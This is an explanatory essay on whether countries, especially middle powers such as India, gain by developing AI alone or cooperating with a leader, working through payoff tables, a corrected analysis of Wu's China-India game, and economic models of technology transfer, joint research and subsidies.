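# Does it pay a country to develop AI alone or with a rival? Models, evidence and advice to middle powers

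## What the countries choose and what they stand to gain

Governments can develop artificial intelligence (AI) on their own, get it from a country that is further ahead, or agree with their rivals to develop it more slowly. Which option pays best depends on what other countries do, and game theory is the mathematical study of decisions like this. Here, the leader is the country with the more advanced AI, and the follower is the country behind it.

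The follower can spend its limited budget on its own models, chips and engineers or on winning the leader's help. The value of each option depends on what the leader does. Years of seeking the leader's help bring nothing if it finally refuses, while a home-grown model may duplicate something the leader would have sold for less. India is in roughly this position. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, and the commentators Kapoor and Saad see a possible conundrum for India, which has yet to build sovereign AI and is wary of depending on someone else's.

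Help can also stop after it has started. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required the American company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

### Who leads and who follows

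The United States leads in AI and China is second. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among publicly available models on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run, was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score an American model had reached 93 days earlier. Other estimates of the gap are larger. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that the best open-weight model trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) thought the Chinese lag could grow to nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The difference in hardware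 is much larger. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in a later issue of the newsletter, about 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

Other countries trail the United States and China in AI. In 2025 the United States produced 59 of the models that Epoch AI lists as notable, China 35 and South Korea eight, according to South Korean government figures cited by Brookings. South Korea is a typical middle power, an economy with real resources and influence that cannot match the United States or China at the frontier of AI. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what "middle power" means. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) replace the usual ranking by wealth with two criteria. No developer headquartered in the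 country has trained a frontier model, but the country's market, regional influence or regulation gives it some influence over how companies deploy models. They take their threshold for a frontier model, 10²⁶ computing operations, from a Californian law. France and Canada are the boundary cases, because France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere release general-purpose models but fall below the threshold on estimated computing power. The definition also includes Kenya and Nigeria, which a definition based on wealth would exclude.

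### Three things called cooperation

People use the word "cooperation" for very different arrangements. In technology sharing, one country gives or sells another its AI knowledge, models or chips. The buyer can be a rival. In December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) defends that decision against the charge that it sells out national security. Mutual restraint is an agreement to develop AI more slowly or more safely than each country could alone, and it most resembles an arms control treaty. In pooling, several followers build or buy AI together. For example, Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share large training runs and computing infrastructure.

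A result about one kind of cooperation does not carry over to another, because each kind exposes participants to a different risk. A leader that shares technology may be equipping a competitor. Under mutual restraint, no technology changes hands, but each side worries that the other will secretly break the agreement. Countries that pool resources have less to fear from each other's progress, but each would like the others to pay. A model in which the leader does best by keeping its technology to itself therefore does not show whether that leader should sign a safety agreement. The leader might well refuse to share in order to protect its lead but still accept restraint, because an accident abroad would hurt it too.

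The arrangements also interact, because Chinese capability comes partly from domestic chips, talent and data and partly from American sources, such as smuggled chips and distillation. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore argue that the present gap between the two countries is a poor guide to whether the United States should slow down. That decision depends on how large the gap would be if it did, which a figure measured while both countries are developing AI at full speed does not show.

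### What goes into a payoff

A payoff is the value a country gets from an outcome. For AI, it has four parts. Progress is how capable the country's AI becomes. Market share is the country's portion of AI sales. Private benefit is the gains that stay inside the country, such as better health care, education and productivity, as distinct from sales abroad. The fourth part is the country's portion of any shared harm, meaning accidents or misuse whose effects cross borders, and it is subtracted from the other three.

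Economists call a good "rival" if one party's use of it leaves less for others. Market share is rival because the shares add up to 100%. Private benefit mostly is not, since a hospital in Delhi that gets better at reading scans takes nothing from a hospital in Shanghai. Progress is partly rival, because knowledge can spread without its first owner losing it, but a chip or an engineer can only be in one place at a time. Any first-mover advantage, meaning an extra payoff for reaching some decisive capability first, is also rival, because only one country can collect it. Shared harm is not rival, because harm to one country does not leave less for others. A small number of developers make the most consequential decisions about general-purpose models, as Schwab and colleagues note, and the risks are global.

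How much weight a government gives each benefit matters as much as which benefits are on the list. A government that cares mainly about sales and being first will count a rival's gain as its own loss, while one that mainly wants better hospitals has far less reason to mind if a rival gains too.

### Reading a payoff table

In this example, two countries, A and B, are equally strong, and all the numbers are assumed for illustration. Each has AI know-how worth 10 to it. Getting the other's know-how would add 4, and sharing its own would lose it 1 in sales to a better-equipped competitor. Each country decides whether to share without knowing the other's decision. Each cell shows A's payoff first, then B's.

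| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 13, 13 | 9, 14 |
| **A withholds** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

A's best response is the choice that gives A the most for a given choice by B. If B shares, A gets 13 by sharing and 14 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets 9 by sharing and 10 by withholding. Withholding is therefore A's dominant strategy, a choice that does better whatever the other side does. B's numbers mirror A's, so both withhold and get 10. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone, even though both countries would get 13 if they both shared.

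Now suppose the two bodies of know-how work better in combination, so that each country gets 2 more if both share. Mutual sharing pays 15. Withholding is still the best response to withholding, but the best response to sharing is now to share, so the table has two Nash equilibria and A has to guess what B will do. If B shares with probability *q*, then on average

- sharing gives A 15*q* + 9(1 − *q*) = 9 + 6*q*
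- withholding gives A 14*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 + 4*q*

The two are equal at *q* = 1/2, so A should share only if it thinks B is more likely than not to share.

A player can also choose between its options at random with fixed probabilities, which is called a mixed strategy. If both countries share with probability 1/2, each has an expected payoff of 12 and neither can do better by changing its own odds, so this is a third equilibrium. Governments do not decide chip exports at random, so it is usually more sensible to read the probabilities as what each side expects of the other. Mixed strategies are most useful in games where no pair of definite choices is stable, such as Wu's model of China and India in *Game-Theoretic Framework for International AI Cooperation*.

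### Five games

Small changes to the example produce five standard games. In the table below, C stands for cooperating (here, sharing) and D for defecting (withholding). The country's own choice comes first in each pair, so DC is what a country gets by defecting while the other cooperates.

| Game | Change to the example | Order of each country's payoffs | Nash equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
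| Prisoner's dilemma | none | DC 14 > CC 13 > DD 10 > CD 9 | both withhold |
| Stag hunt | each gains 2 more if both share | CC 15 > DC 14 > DD 10 > CD 9 | both share, or both withhold |
| Chicken | each loses 2 if both withhold | DC 14 > CC 13 > CD 9 > DD 8 | one shares and the other withholds |
| Deadlock | sharing costs 5 instead of 1 | DC 14 > DD 10 > CC 9 > CD 5 | both withhold |
| Harmony | sharing earns 1 instead of costing 1 | CC 15 > DC 14 > CD 11 > DD 10 | both share |

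In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects are held in separate cells, and each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. It is one kind of coordination game, and some writers call it a trust dilemma. In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and the worst outcome for each is that neither gives way, so the game suits cases where shared harm is the main concern.

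The prisoner's dilemma and deadlock lead to the same behaviour, so someone who sees two countries guarding their models cannot tell from that alone which game they are in. In a prisoner's dilemma both would gain from an agreement they could enforce, whereas in deadlock there is nothing to agree on, since both prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, an essay on how states cooperate with no authority above them, Oye (1985) passes on a rule of thumb from the political scientist Harrison Wagner. An observer who sees conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common interest, and one who sees cooperation should suspect harmony before asking how the parties overcame the temptation to defect.

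Oye's test for harmony is whether a country would rather be the only one to cooperate than the only one to defect. The harmony row above fails this test, because a country gets 11 if it alone cooperates and 14 if it alone defects. But sharing is still its best choice whatever the other side does, so dominance is the safer criterion.

Babic and Wong argue from the nature of AI that countries are in a stag hunt and would do better to cooperate. This conclusion may be right, but their argument does not establish it. They point out that a company can shut people out of its model, as OpenAI did with users in China, but that one person's use does not deprive another, as DeepSeek's openly licensed models show. Some economists, they write, call a situation with goods of this sort a stag hunt. Know-how in the example above is also such a good, because A can refuse to share it and B's use of it leaves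 A's copy intact. Yet the unmodified example is a prisoner's dilemma, and with a larger loss of sales it becomes deadlock. It becomes a stag hunt when combining the two bodies of knowledge brings an extra gain that exceeds the loss of sales. Babic and Wong make a better case when they name actual joint gains, such as avoiding an escalation that starts from an exaggerated view of the other side's threat, though someone still has to estimate how large those gains are.

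The size of the payoffs also affects how much a country in a stag hunt must trust its partner before sharing is the better choice. Oye writes that only the order of payoffs counts in a game played once, which is true of the list of definite-choice equilibria but not of the trust required. Suppose that A loses 5 instead of 1 when it shares with a partner who gives nothing back, perhaps because the partner uses the know-how to take A's customers. The order in the stag hunt row stays the same, but A now needs to be more than five-sixths sure that B will share, instead of more than half sure.

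A leader and a follower may also rank the outcomes differently. Suppose the leader has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and refuses to cooperate whatever the follower does, while the follower has those of a stag hunt and prefers to cooperate if the leader will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) argues that the dilemma remains, because the follower expects the leader to refuse and so refuses too, leaving both worse off than if they had cooperated. But the follower must know the leader's payoffs and that the leader will act on them, whereas in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma each side need only know its own payoffs. A follower that wrongly expects the leader to cooperate will cooperate alone, which is its worst outcome.

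## A leader that can share or withhold, and a follower that can join or build alone

Wu models AI cooperation between China and India as a game. China, the leader, can offer to share its technology or keep a monopoly on it. India, the follower, can seek China's cooperation or spend its money on independent research. Wu chose the payoffs to fit an argument about which outcomes each country should prefer, rather than deriving them from data. India's payoff comes first in each cell.

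| | China shares | China withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **India seeks cooperation** | 5, 6 | 3, 8 |
| **India builds alone** | 4, 10 | 4, 7 |

India does best, with 5, when both countries cooperate. Its AI progresses faster, its schools and hospitals improve, and it wins a larger share of the world market. It has to pay China a patent fee, but Wu judges this small beside the gains. Wu values building alone at 4, whether or not China is willing to share. India saves the fee but progresses more slowly, so it gets less market share and private benefit. India does worst, with 3, when China refuses its request, because the time and money it spent on persuasion could have gone to research.

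China does worst, with 6, when cooperation succeeds. It earns the patent fee and a reputation for openness, but India then competes with the same technology and takes a large part of China's market. If China offers no help and India seeks none, China gets 7. It gets 8 if India asks for help and China refuses, because the wasted effort leaves India a weaker competitor. China does best, with 10, when it offers help and India does not take it up. Wu reasons that the offer improves China's image abroad, which helps its diplomacy and trade, and that China gives up almost nothing because no technology leaves the country.

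### Solving the game

No pair of definite choices is stable. If India seeks cooperation, China does better by withholding (a payoff of 8 rather than 6). If China withholds, India does better by building alone (4 rather than 3). China then does better by offering to share (10 rather than 7), and India does better by accepting (5 rather than 4), which starts the cycle again.

The only equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies, where each country's probabilities leave the other indifferent between its two options. China shares with probability *p*, and India seeks cooperation with probability *q*.

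- India expects 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 2*p* from seeking cooperation and 4 from building alone. These are equal at *p* = 1/2.
- China expects 6*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 − 4*q* from sharing and 8*q* + 7(1 − *q*) = 7 + *q* from withholding. These are equal at *q* = 3/5.

India's expected payoff is 4, the same as it gets by building alone, and China's is 7.6. China shares its technology only if it agrees to India's request, which happens 30% of the time. In another 30% of cases, India asks and China refuses.

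Wu gets a different answer. The paper correctly writes China's expected payoff as 3*p* − 5*pq* + *q* + 7, but then takes the derivative with respect to *q*, India's probability, and sets it to zero. This gives 1 − 5*p* = 0, so *p* = 1/5. Sharing with that probability guarantees China an expected payoff of 7.6 whatever India does, but an equilibrium needs the probability that makes India indifferent between seeking help and going alone. If China shared one time in five, India would expect 3.4 from seeking help and 4 from going alone, so it would always go alone, and China would then do better by always offering. Wu also describes the solution as the maximum of China's payoff, which could be as high as 10.

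Wu's broader conclusion still holds after the correction. India always wants China to share more often, while China wants India to ask less often whenever *p* is above 1/5. Their interests therefore still conflict at the true equilibrium, where *p* is 1/2.

The exact probabilities deserve little trust, though, because each country's odds depend on the other's payoffs. If mutual cooperation became worth 6 to India instead of 5, China would share one time in three instead of one in two, and India would still expect only 4. It is hard to believe that China would behave like this.

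### The image premium and other assumptions

The cycle depends on China's payoff of 10 for an offer that India does not accept. If this payoff were below 7, meaning that the offer's drawbacks for China outweighed the benefit to its image, withholding would be China's dominant strategy and India would build alone. *South-South cooperation* (Tao, 2025) describes how China presents itself as a partner that helps developing countries build up their AI. This suggests that China values the image, but it doesn't show how much. The benefit also might not last, since other governments might stop giving China credit for offers that it makes mainly when nobody will accept them.

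In Wu's reasoning, China gets the image benefit whenever it is willing to share, whether or not India accepts. Suppose the benefit is worth 3 in both cases, the difference between 10 and 7. Without it, China would get only 3 from successful cooperation. Any benefit between 0 and 5 produces the cycle. If the benefit were more than 5, sharing would be China's best choice whatever India did, and India would then join. No measurement supports a value of 3 over 1 or 6.

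The order of moves also affects whether China offers to share, though India builds alone in either order. Wu calls the framework a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds after seeing the move, but solves it as if both moved at once. If China had to commit first, it would withhold, because it gets 7 when both go their own way and 6 when India accepts. If India moved first, it would build alone, because it would foresee that China would refuse a request. China would then offer to share, since the offer would lose it nothing.

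Wu also makes India choose between asking and building, although a government can do some of each. *Sovereign AI* (2025) models a planner in an economy like India's who divides a limited budget among parts of the AI system, such as computing infrastructure and models. The planner struggles to achieve control over AI models if either data or computing power lags behind, but no foreign country responds to the planner's choices. In Wu's table, India loses 1 if China refuses and gains 1 if China agrees, so asking is worthwhile only if China is more likely than not to agree. If India divided its budget, kept most of its research going during the talks and lost only 0.25 from a refusal, a chance better than one in five would be enough.

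Finally, Wu assumes that India gets 4 from building alone whatever China does. This rules out spillover, which is progress by one developer that reaches its competitors without payment. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models restraint between a leader and a follower, and its follower advances partly through its own research and partly through knowledge that spreads from the leader. If India can learn from models that Chinese companies publish for anyone to download, building alone is worth more than Wu assumes and a deal with China adds less.

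Wu's model therefore illustrates how a leader and a follower can fail to cooperate, but it is very weak evidence that China and India are in this position. Wu accepts that the payoffs rest only on theory and suggests that data on GDP and market shares could improve them.

### When a deal can leave both better off

If a unit of payoff is worth the same to both countries and one can pay the other, their payoffs can be added together. The total is 11 in three of the four cells in Wu's table and 14 in the fourth, where India does not accept China's offer. Compared with independence, successful sharing moves one unit from China to India and leaves the total unchanged.

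An extra licence fee cannot fix this. If India pays a further fee *F*, it gets 5 − *F*, which beats the 4 it can get alone only if *F* is below 1. China gets 6 + *F*, which beats the 7 it gets without a deal only if *F* is above 1. A fee of exactly 1 would leave both countries no better off than without a deal.

A country's outside option is what it gets if there is no deal. Let *G* be the follower's gain from the technology and *L* the leader's loss from sharing it, each measured against that country's outside option. A fee *F* leaves both better off only if *L* < *F* < *G*, so a deal is possible only if the follower gains more than the leader loses. Sales that move from the leader to the follower add the same amount to *G* and *L*, so they cannot make a deal possible. The follower's private benefit can, because it adds only to *G*. This suggests that a follower that wants AI mainly for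 use at home should find it easier to reach a deal than one that wants to export.

A simple market shows how much private benefit can matter. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (2025) considers a government that wants a foreign firm to pass know-how to a local competitor. Both firms sell the same product. The foreign firm's cost per unit is zero, and the local firm's falls from 1 to 0 as it learns. Suppose that there is no tax and that the price equals 2 minus the total quantity sold. The model's formulas then give these results:

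| | No transfer | Half the know-how | All the know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign firm's profit | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Local firm's profit | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Local consumers' benefit | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

Consumers' benefit here is what the product is worth to them minus what they pay. A complete transfer costs the foreign firm 0.56 and earns the local firm only 0.44, so the local firm could not cover the foreign firm's loss out of its own profit. But competition also lowers the price, which is worth 0.39 to local consumers. The country as a whole gains 0.83, so its government could compensate the foreign firm and still leave the country better off.

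Some evidence comes from technology transfers to China, though not in AI. *The Dynamics of Technology Transfer* (Choi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) studies joint ventures in which American companies got access to the Chinese market and cheaper labour, while their technology spread to Chinese firms. Using a two-country model fitted to data on companies and patents, it estimates that if the United States had banned these ventures from 1999, American welfare would have been 1.2% higher and Chinese welfare 10.3% lower, each expressed as a permanent change in that country's own consumption.

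These percentages are of different totals, so they don't show on their own whether China gained more than the United States lost. As a rough guide, China gained more if its long-run consumption is above about 12% of American consumption. This threshold is low, so the condition for a mutually beneficial deal was probably met. The United States still lost because companies made the deals and each considered only its own profit. The ban would have cut the profits of the large American firms that could form joint ventures by 22%, but raised those of their smaller American competitors by 4.9% and real wages by 2.9%. When Choi and colleagues changed the model so that the large firms had to compensate those competitors, the firms formed far fewer ventures and a ban made the United States worse off.

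Wu's model cannot capture this problem because it treats China as a single player. The problem seems likely to matter for AI, where companies often decide what to license or release. A deal can be good for the company that sells the technology and bad for its country, even if the buyer gains enough that it could have compensated everyone who lost. Governments may also have reasons to intervene even when companies do not make this kind of mistake. *Technological rivalry and optimal dynamic policy in an open economy* (Bai, Jin and Lu, 2025) finds that a country has an incentive to influence innovation abroad even when private innovation is efficient.

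### Sharing the basic tools and keeping the best

Wu recommends that China share fundamental AI technology with India but keep its most advanced technology to itself. China would improve its image without losing its competitive position, and India would progress faster. Wu's payoff table does not include this option, so the calculations do not support the recommendation.

The simplest way to add partial sharing is to assume that sharing half the technology gives each country the average of what it gets when China shares and when it refuses. If India seeks cooperation, India then gets 4 and China gets 7, the same as under independence. For partial sharing to be stable, India must get more than 4 and China more than the 8 it would get by refusing, so their payoffs must total more than 12. (With a binding agreement signed in advance, China would need only more than 7.) The basic tools would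 therefore have to give India a large part of the benefit without taking much of China's market, or earn China most of the image gain. Some tools may well do this, but Wu gives no evidence about which.

Trade theory supports the idea better. *International Technology Transfer* (Ruffin and Jones, 2007) models two countries and two goods, where the advanced country has the better technology for both. Giving away the technology in which its lead is smaller always benefits the advanced country, because it already imports that good and now gets it more cheaply. Giving away the technology in which its lead is larger helps only under a further condition on productivity. *The technology transfer paradox* (Jones and Ruffin, 2008) finds that, for certain relative sizes of the two countries, the advanced country can gain even if someone steals the technology in which its lead is larger.

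The benefit in the second-best case comes from imports, so it depends on what the leader buys from the follower. Wu mentions that India is strong in software outsourcing. If basic AI tools made Indian software services cheaper, China would gain as a customer but could lose if Chinese and Indian companies competed to sell the same services to other countries.

Partly damaging a rival's industry can also be worse for a country than either helping it or destroying it. *Sabotage as Industrial Policy* (Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, 2024) estimates how American income changes when the United States raises or lowers the productivity of a foreign industry. For semiconductors, it finds that partly damaging foreign production lowers American real income, because Americans keep importing the chips and pay more for them. Destroying foreign production raises American income, because production moves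 to the United States and American wages rise relative to foreign ones. Helping the foreign industry also raises American income.

The two-firm market above has a similar dip. Teaching the local firm half of the know-how costs the foreign firm 0.31, while the local firm and consumers together gain only 0.29. No payment could therefore leave both sides better off, although one could for a complete transfer. Half the know-how produces a loss overall because the local firm takes sales from the foreign firm while still producing at a higher cost.

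Liu and colleagues assume that the foreign country does not respond, which is a serious limitation for AI policy. In Choi and colleagues' model, Chinese firms respond to a ban on joint ventures by innovating more, but the ban still makes China catch up much more slowly.

A leader can also restrict some industries and leave others open. *Did US Multinationals Transfer Too Much Technology to China?* (Choi and Shin, 2025) reports that the United States would have gained more by banning joint ventures only in industries where it had a large technological lead than by banning all of them. But under the narrower ban, American firms would have innovated less, since a firm that built up a large lead would lose the option of a joint venture. The timing of a ban also matters. A complete ban starting in 2025 would have lowered American welfare by 0.7%, because Chinese firms had already caught up so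 far that there was less technology left to leak.

### When the technology also has military uses

So far the leader's reason for withholding has been commercial. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) gives a military reason, and its model of a leader and a follower is much more complete than Wu's. It is about general-purpose technology, not AI specifically. The leader first decides whether to offer its technology, and the follower (the "laggard") decides whether to accept. Each country then divides its resources between weapons and consumer goods. If there is peace, each consumes what it has made. If there is conflict, all the consumer goods go into a common pool, and each country takes a share equal to its share of the weapons.

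Better technology lets the laggard make more goods, which increases what the leader might win in a conflict, but it also lets the laggard make more weapons. A laggard that is far behind puts all its resources into weapons, so a small improvement only makes it more dangerous. Once it is productive enough to make consumer goods too, further improvements benefit the leader.

The leader therefore shares only with a laggard that is already productive enough. If the two countries have equal resources and the transfer is free, the model's equations give these minimums for the laggard's productivity before the transfer, as a percentage of the leader's.

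| Laggard's productivity after the transfer, relative to the leader's | Conflict is certain | Peace and conflict are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 60% | 22.5% | 8% |

Below these levels, the leader blocks the transfer and the laggard stays in what Camacho and colleagues call a "low-technology trap". A laggard is more likely to be in the trap if it cannot make good use of the technology or if the world is less secure. If conflict is certain, the leader never shares with a laggard that could reach at most a third of the leader's productivity.

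Choi and colleagues' model works differently, but in it too the leader has most to gain from withholding when the gap is large. This is bad news for countries far behind, which may need the help most. But neither model includes a first-mover advantage. A leader that feared losing a race to some decisive capability might worry more about a close rival than a distant one. Camacho and colleagues also leave out commercial rivalry, so if peace were certain, their leader would not care whether it shared.

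Camacho and colleagues explain that if the technology is useful only for making consumer goods, the leader would want to share it but the follower might refuse. With the new technology, the follower would move resources out of weapons while the leader built more of them, so the follower could lose more in a conflict than it gained from higher production. Refusal is most likely when the gap is large and the follower can absorb little of the technology. A follower might therefore have good reason to turn down even free help. In Wu's game, by contrast, India always accepts an offer that it expects China to honour.

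Camacho and colleagues tested the main model with data on patents that inventors from one country obtained in another between 1995 and 2018, using sanctions as a sign of possible conflict. Where sanctions were in place, patents flowed less from leaders to laggards than between other pairs of countries, especially if the technological gap was large or the laggard had little capacity to absorb technology. This fits the model, but the test is indirect. Companies patent abroad partly to stop others from copying their inventions, so a patent does not necessarily mean that the owner has shared the know-how needed to use it.

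## What the economics of joint research says about sharing with a competitor

Fierce competitors have often done research together. For example, 14 leading American semiconductor firms formed the consortium Sematech soon after a 1984 law allowed such cooperation (Goeree and Hinloopen 2005, *Cooperation in the Classroom*). Economists have modeled when this is profitable. Their models are a better starting point than Wu's table because they derive payoffs from prices and costs and allow for spillover, which Wu's assumptions rule out.

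### The spillover threshold

The standard model comes from *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988). Two firms sell the same product at a price of *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is their total output. Research of *x*₁ costs firm 1 γ*x*₁²/2, so each further unit of research costs more than the last. Firm 1's cost per unit of output starts at *A* and falls by its own research plus a fraction β of firm 2's, to *A* − *x*₁ − β*x*₂. The fraction β ranges from 0, when no research leaks, to 1, when all of it does. The firms first choose how much research to do, either separately or jointly, and in both cases then compete in the market.

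Solving the market stage first gives firm 1's output:

*q*₁ = [(*a* − *A*) + (2 − β)*x*₁ + (2β − 1)*x*₂] / 3*b*

Firm 2's research lowers firm 1's costs through spillover, but it also makes firm 2 a stronger competitor. The term 2β − 1 is the net effect, so when firm 2 does more research, firm 1 sells more if β is above 1/2 and less if it is below.

Each firm's profit is *bq*² minus its research cost. A firm choosing alone considers only the effect of its research on its own output, 2 − β. Firms choosing jointly add the effect on the partner, 2β − 1, which makes 1 + β in total. Two identical firms therefore each choose

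- separately, *x* = (*a* − *A*)(2 − β) / [4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- jointly, *x* = (*a* − *A*)(1 + β) / [4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)²]

Joint research is larger when 1 + β exceeds 2 − β, that is, when β is above 1/2. The table uses assumed values of *b* = 1, γ = 2 and *a* − *A* = 10.

| | β = 0.2, separate | β = 0.2, joint | β = 0.8, separate | β = 0.8, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research by each firm | 2.63 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 3.13 |
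| Fall in each firm's unit cost | 3.16 | 1.90 | 3.16 | 5.63 |
| Profit of each firm | 12.3 | 13.2 | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Consumers' benefit | 38.5 | 31.5 | 38.5 | 54.3 |

The firms gain from cooperating in both cases, but for opposite reasons. When little research leaks to the rival, each firm does research partly to take sales from the other, and the agreement lets both spend less on it. Consumers lose 7.0, while the firms together gain 1.8. When most research leaks, each firm does less because its rival would benefit for free, and the agreement raises research by 78%. So two competitors may want a research agreement whether or not it would speed up progress.

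The original article also ranked full collusion, in research and sales, as the arrangement that brings research closest to the level that would be best for producers and consumers together when spillovers are small. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's 1990 erratum corrects this, showing that separate research comes closest if the spillover β is 0.4 or less. In the example with β = 0.2, the best level is 4.69 per firm, so even the separate firms do too little research.

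### Coordinating budgets and sharing results

In this model β stays the same when the firms cooperate, though partners would presumably tell each other more. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, distinguish between coordinating research budgets and sharing results. Firms can do either, both or neither. Goeree and Hinloopen give a two-firm version, in which nothing leaks unless the firms share. With the numbers from their classroom game, their formulas imply these outcomes for each firm:

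| | Research spending | Fall in unit cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18.4 | 4.3 | 23.0 |
| Coordinate budgets only | 3.5 | 1.9 | 28.1 |
| Share results only | 1.8 | 1.9 | 29.9 |
| Both | 9.2 | 4.3 | 32.1 |

Sharing results alone cuts research spending by 90%, because each firm waits for the other to pay. Sharing results and coordinating research lowers costs as much as separate research does, for half the spending. Kamien and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for more general cases. They find that sharing without coordination slows technological improvement and raises prices, while doing both gives the highest combined benefit to producers and consumers if firms compete by choosing quantities.

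Sharing research without coordinating spending does more harm when the two firms' research overlaps. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, moving from no spillover to complete spillover halves each firm's research but leaves the fall in costs unchanged, because one firm's results add to the other's. In Kamien and colleagues' model, spending by one firm also lowers the return on further spending by the other. Two AI developers pursuing different ideas are closer to d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, and two refining the same training method are closer to Kamien and colleagues'. If countries agreed to publish AI research but made no commitment on spending, progress could slow considerably if their developers were refining the same method.

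### When the firms belong to different countries

These models assume that an agreement on research budgets is binding. Companies can enforce such an agreement in court, but countries mostly cannot. If one country secretly breaks the agreement in the first example, the payoffs are as follows.

| | β = 0.2 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the agreement alone | 14.2 | 18.7 |
| Both keep it | 13.2 | 17.4 |
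| No agreement | 12.3 | 16.2 |
| Keeps it alone | 11.3 | 14.8 |

Both columns have the payoff order of a prisoner's dilemma, but how a country would cheat depends on the spillover. With low spillover, it cheats by doing more research than it promised (2.83 instead of 1.59), so inspectors would have to look for hidden laboratories. With high spillover, it cheats by doing less (1.88 instead of 3.13) and relying on its partner's research, so inspectors would have to check for idle laboratories.

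Governments can also subsidise research to help home firms compete with foreign ones. Spencer and Brander's *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (1983) explains why they might do so even when the research has no wider benefits at home. In the model, a home firm and a foreign firm sell in a third country, and the home government commits to a subsidy before the firms decide how much research to do. The foreign firm expects a tougher competitor, so it does less research and sells less, and profit moves to the home country.

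But the other government can do the same. In the example with β = 0.2, if both governments can subsidise research, each chooses to pay about 6.5% of its firm's research costs. Each country's payoff, counted as its firm's profit minus the subsidy, is then 11.83, compared with 12.31 if neither government pays. If one government stops paying while the other continues, its country gets only 11.77, so neither wants to stop first. With β = 0.8, each government pays about 4.8%, and the subsidies raise both countries' payoffs from 16.16 to 16.36 because so much of the extra research reaches the other country.

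*Beat 'em or Join 'em?* (Neary and O'Sullivan, 1999) compares joint research with an export subsidy. Its equations give these payoffs for the home country in the same example.

| | β = 0.2 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate research, no subsidy | 12.3 | 16.2 |
| Joint research, no subsidy | 13.2 | 17.4 |
| Best subsidy, fixed before the firms do research | 18.5 | 17.5 |
| Subsidy chosen after the firms do research | 14.3 | 9.8 |

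The figure of 18.5 comes from a subsidy large enough to drive the foreign firm out of the market. With high spillover, driving it out is no longer worthwhile, and the subsidy does only slightly better than joint research. The figure of 9.8 arises because the home firm does nearly three times as much research as it otherwise would, to attract a bigger subsidy. Neary and O'Sullivan suggest capping subsidies to prevent this.

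They conclude that subsidies are usually slightly better than joint research if the government can commit to them in advance. But the foreign government in their model never retaliates, so the comparison understates the case for joint research between countries. In the β = 0.8 column, the best subsidy leaves the home country 0.2 better off than joint research does and the foreign country 6.1 worse off, which the foreign government seems unlikely to accept.

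Governments may still compete for tax revenue when their firms do research together. Falvey and Teerasuwannajak (2012), in *Competitive and Harmonised R&D Policies for International R&D Alliances involving Asymmetric Firms*, study two firms from different countries, one of them better at research. If the firms coordinate their research budgets and share the profits, each government wants to tax its own firm's research, because the foreign partner bears part of the tax while the government keeps all the revenue. Firms that foresee this may prefer to share results without coordinating budgets. If the governments set policy together, they leave coordinated research untaxed.

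Companies may also undo their governments' plans. According to *Research Joint Ventures, Licensing, and Industrial Policy*, the strategic benefit in Spencer and Brander's argument disappears once firms can license their inventions and pool their research.

### Licensing to remove a rival's reason to invent

*Deterrence by market sharing* (Gallini, 1984) argues that a leader may license its technology to a follower because it fears what the follower would otherwise invent. Suppose a leader earns 10 while it has the market to itself. A follower can spend 3 on research with an even chance of success. If it succeeds, it earns 7 and the leader's earnings fall to 2. If it fails, it earns nothing. On average, the follower makes 0.5 after paying for the research, and the leader earns 6.

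Now the leader offers a licence. Competition reduces the firms' combined earnings to 8, of which the leader gets 6.5 after collecting a licence fee and the follower keeps 1.5. Both are better off than before. The follower also stops its research, since success would now raise its earnings only from 1.5 to 7, an average gain of 2.75 for a cost of 3. Without the threat of invention, the leader would have refused to license and kept its 10. A follower with a credible research programme can therefore get a better deal than one without. In Wu's game, India's independent research never threatens China in this way.

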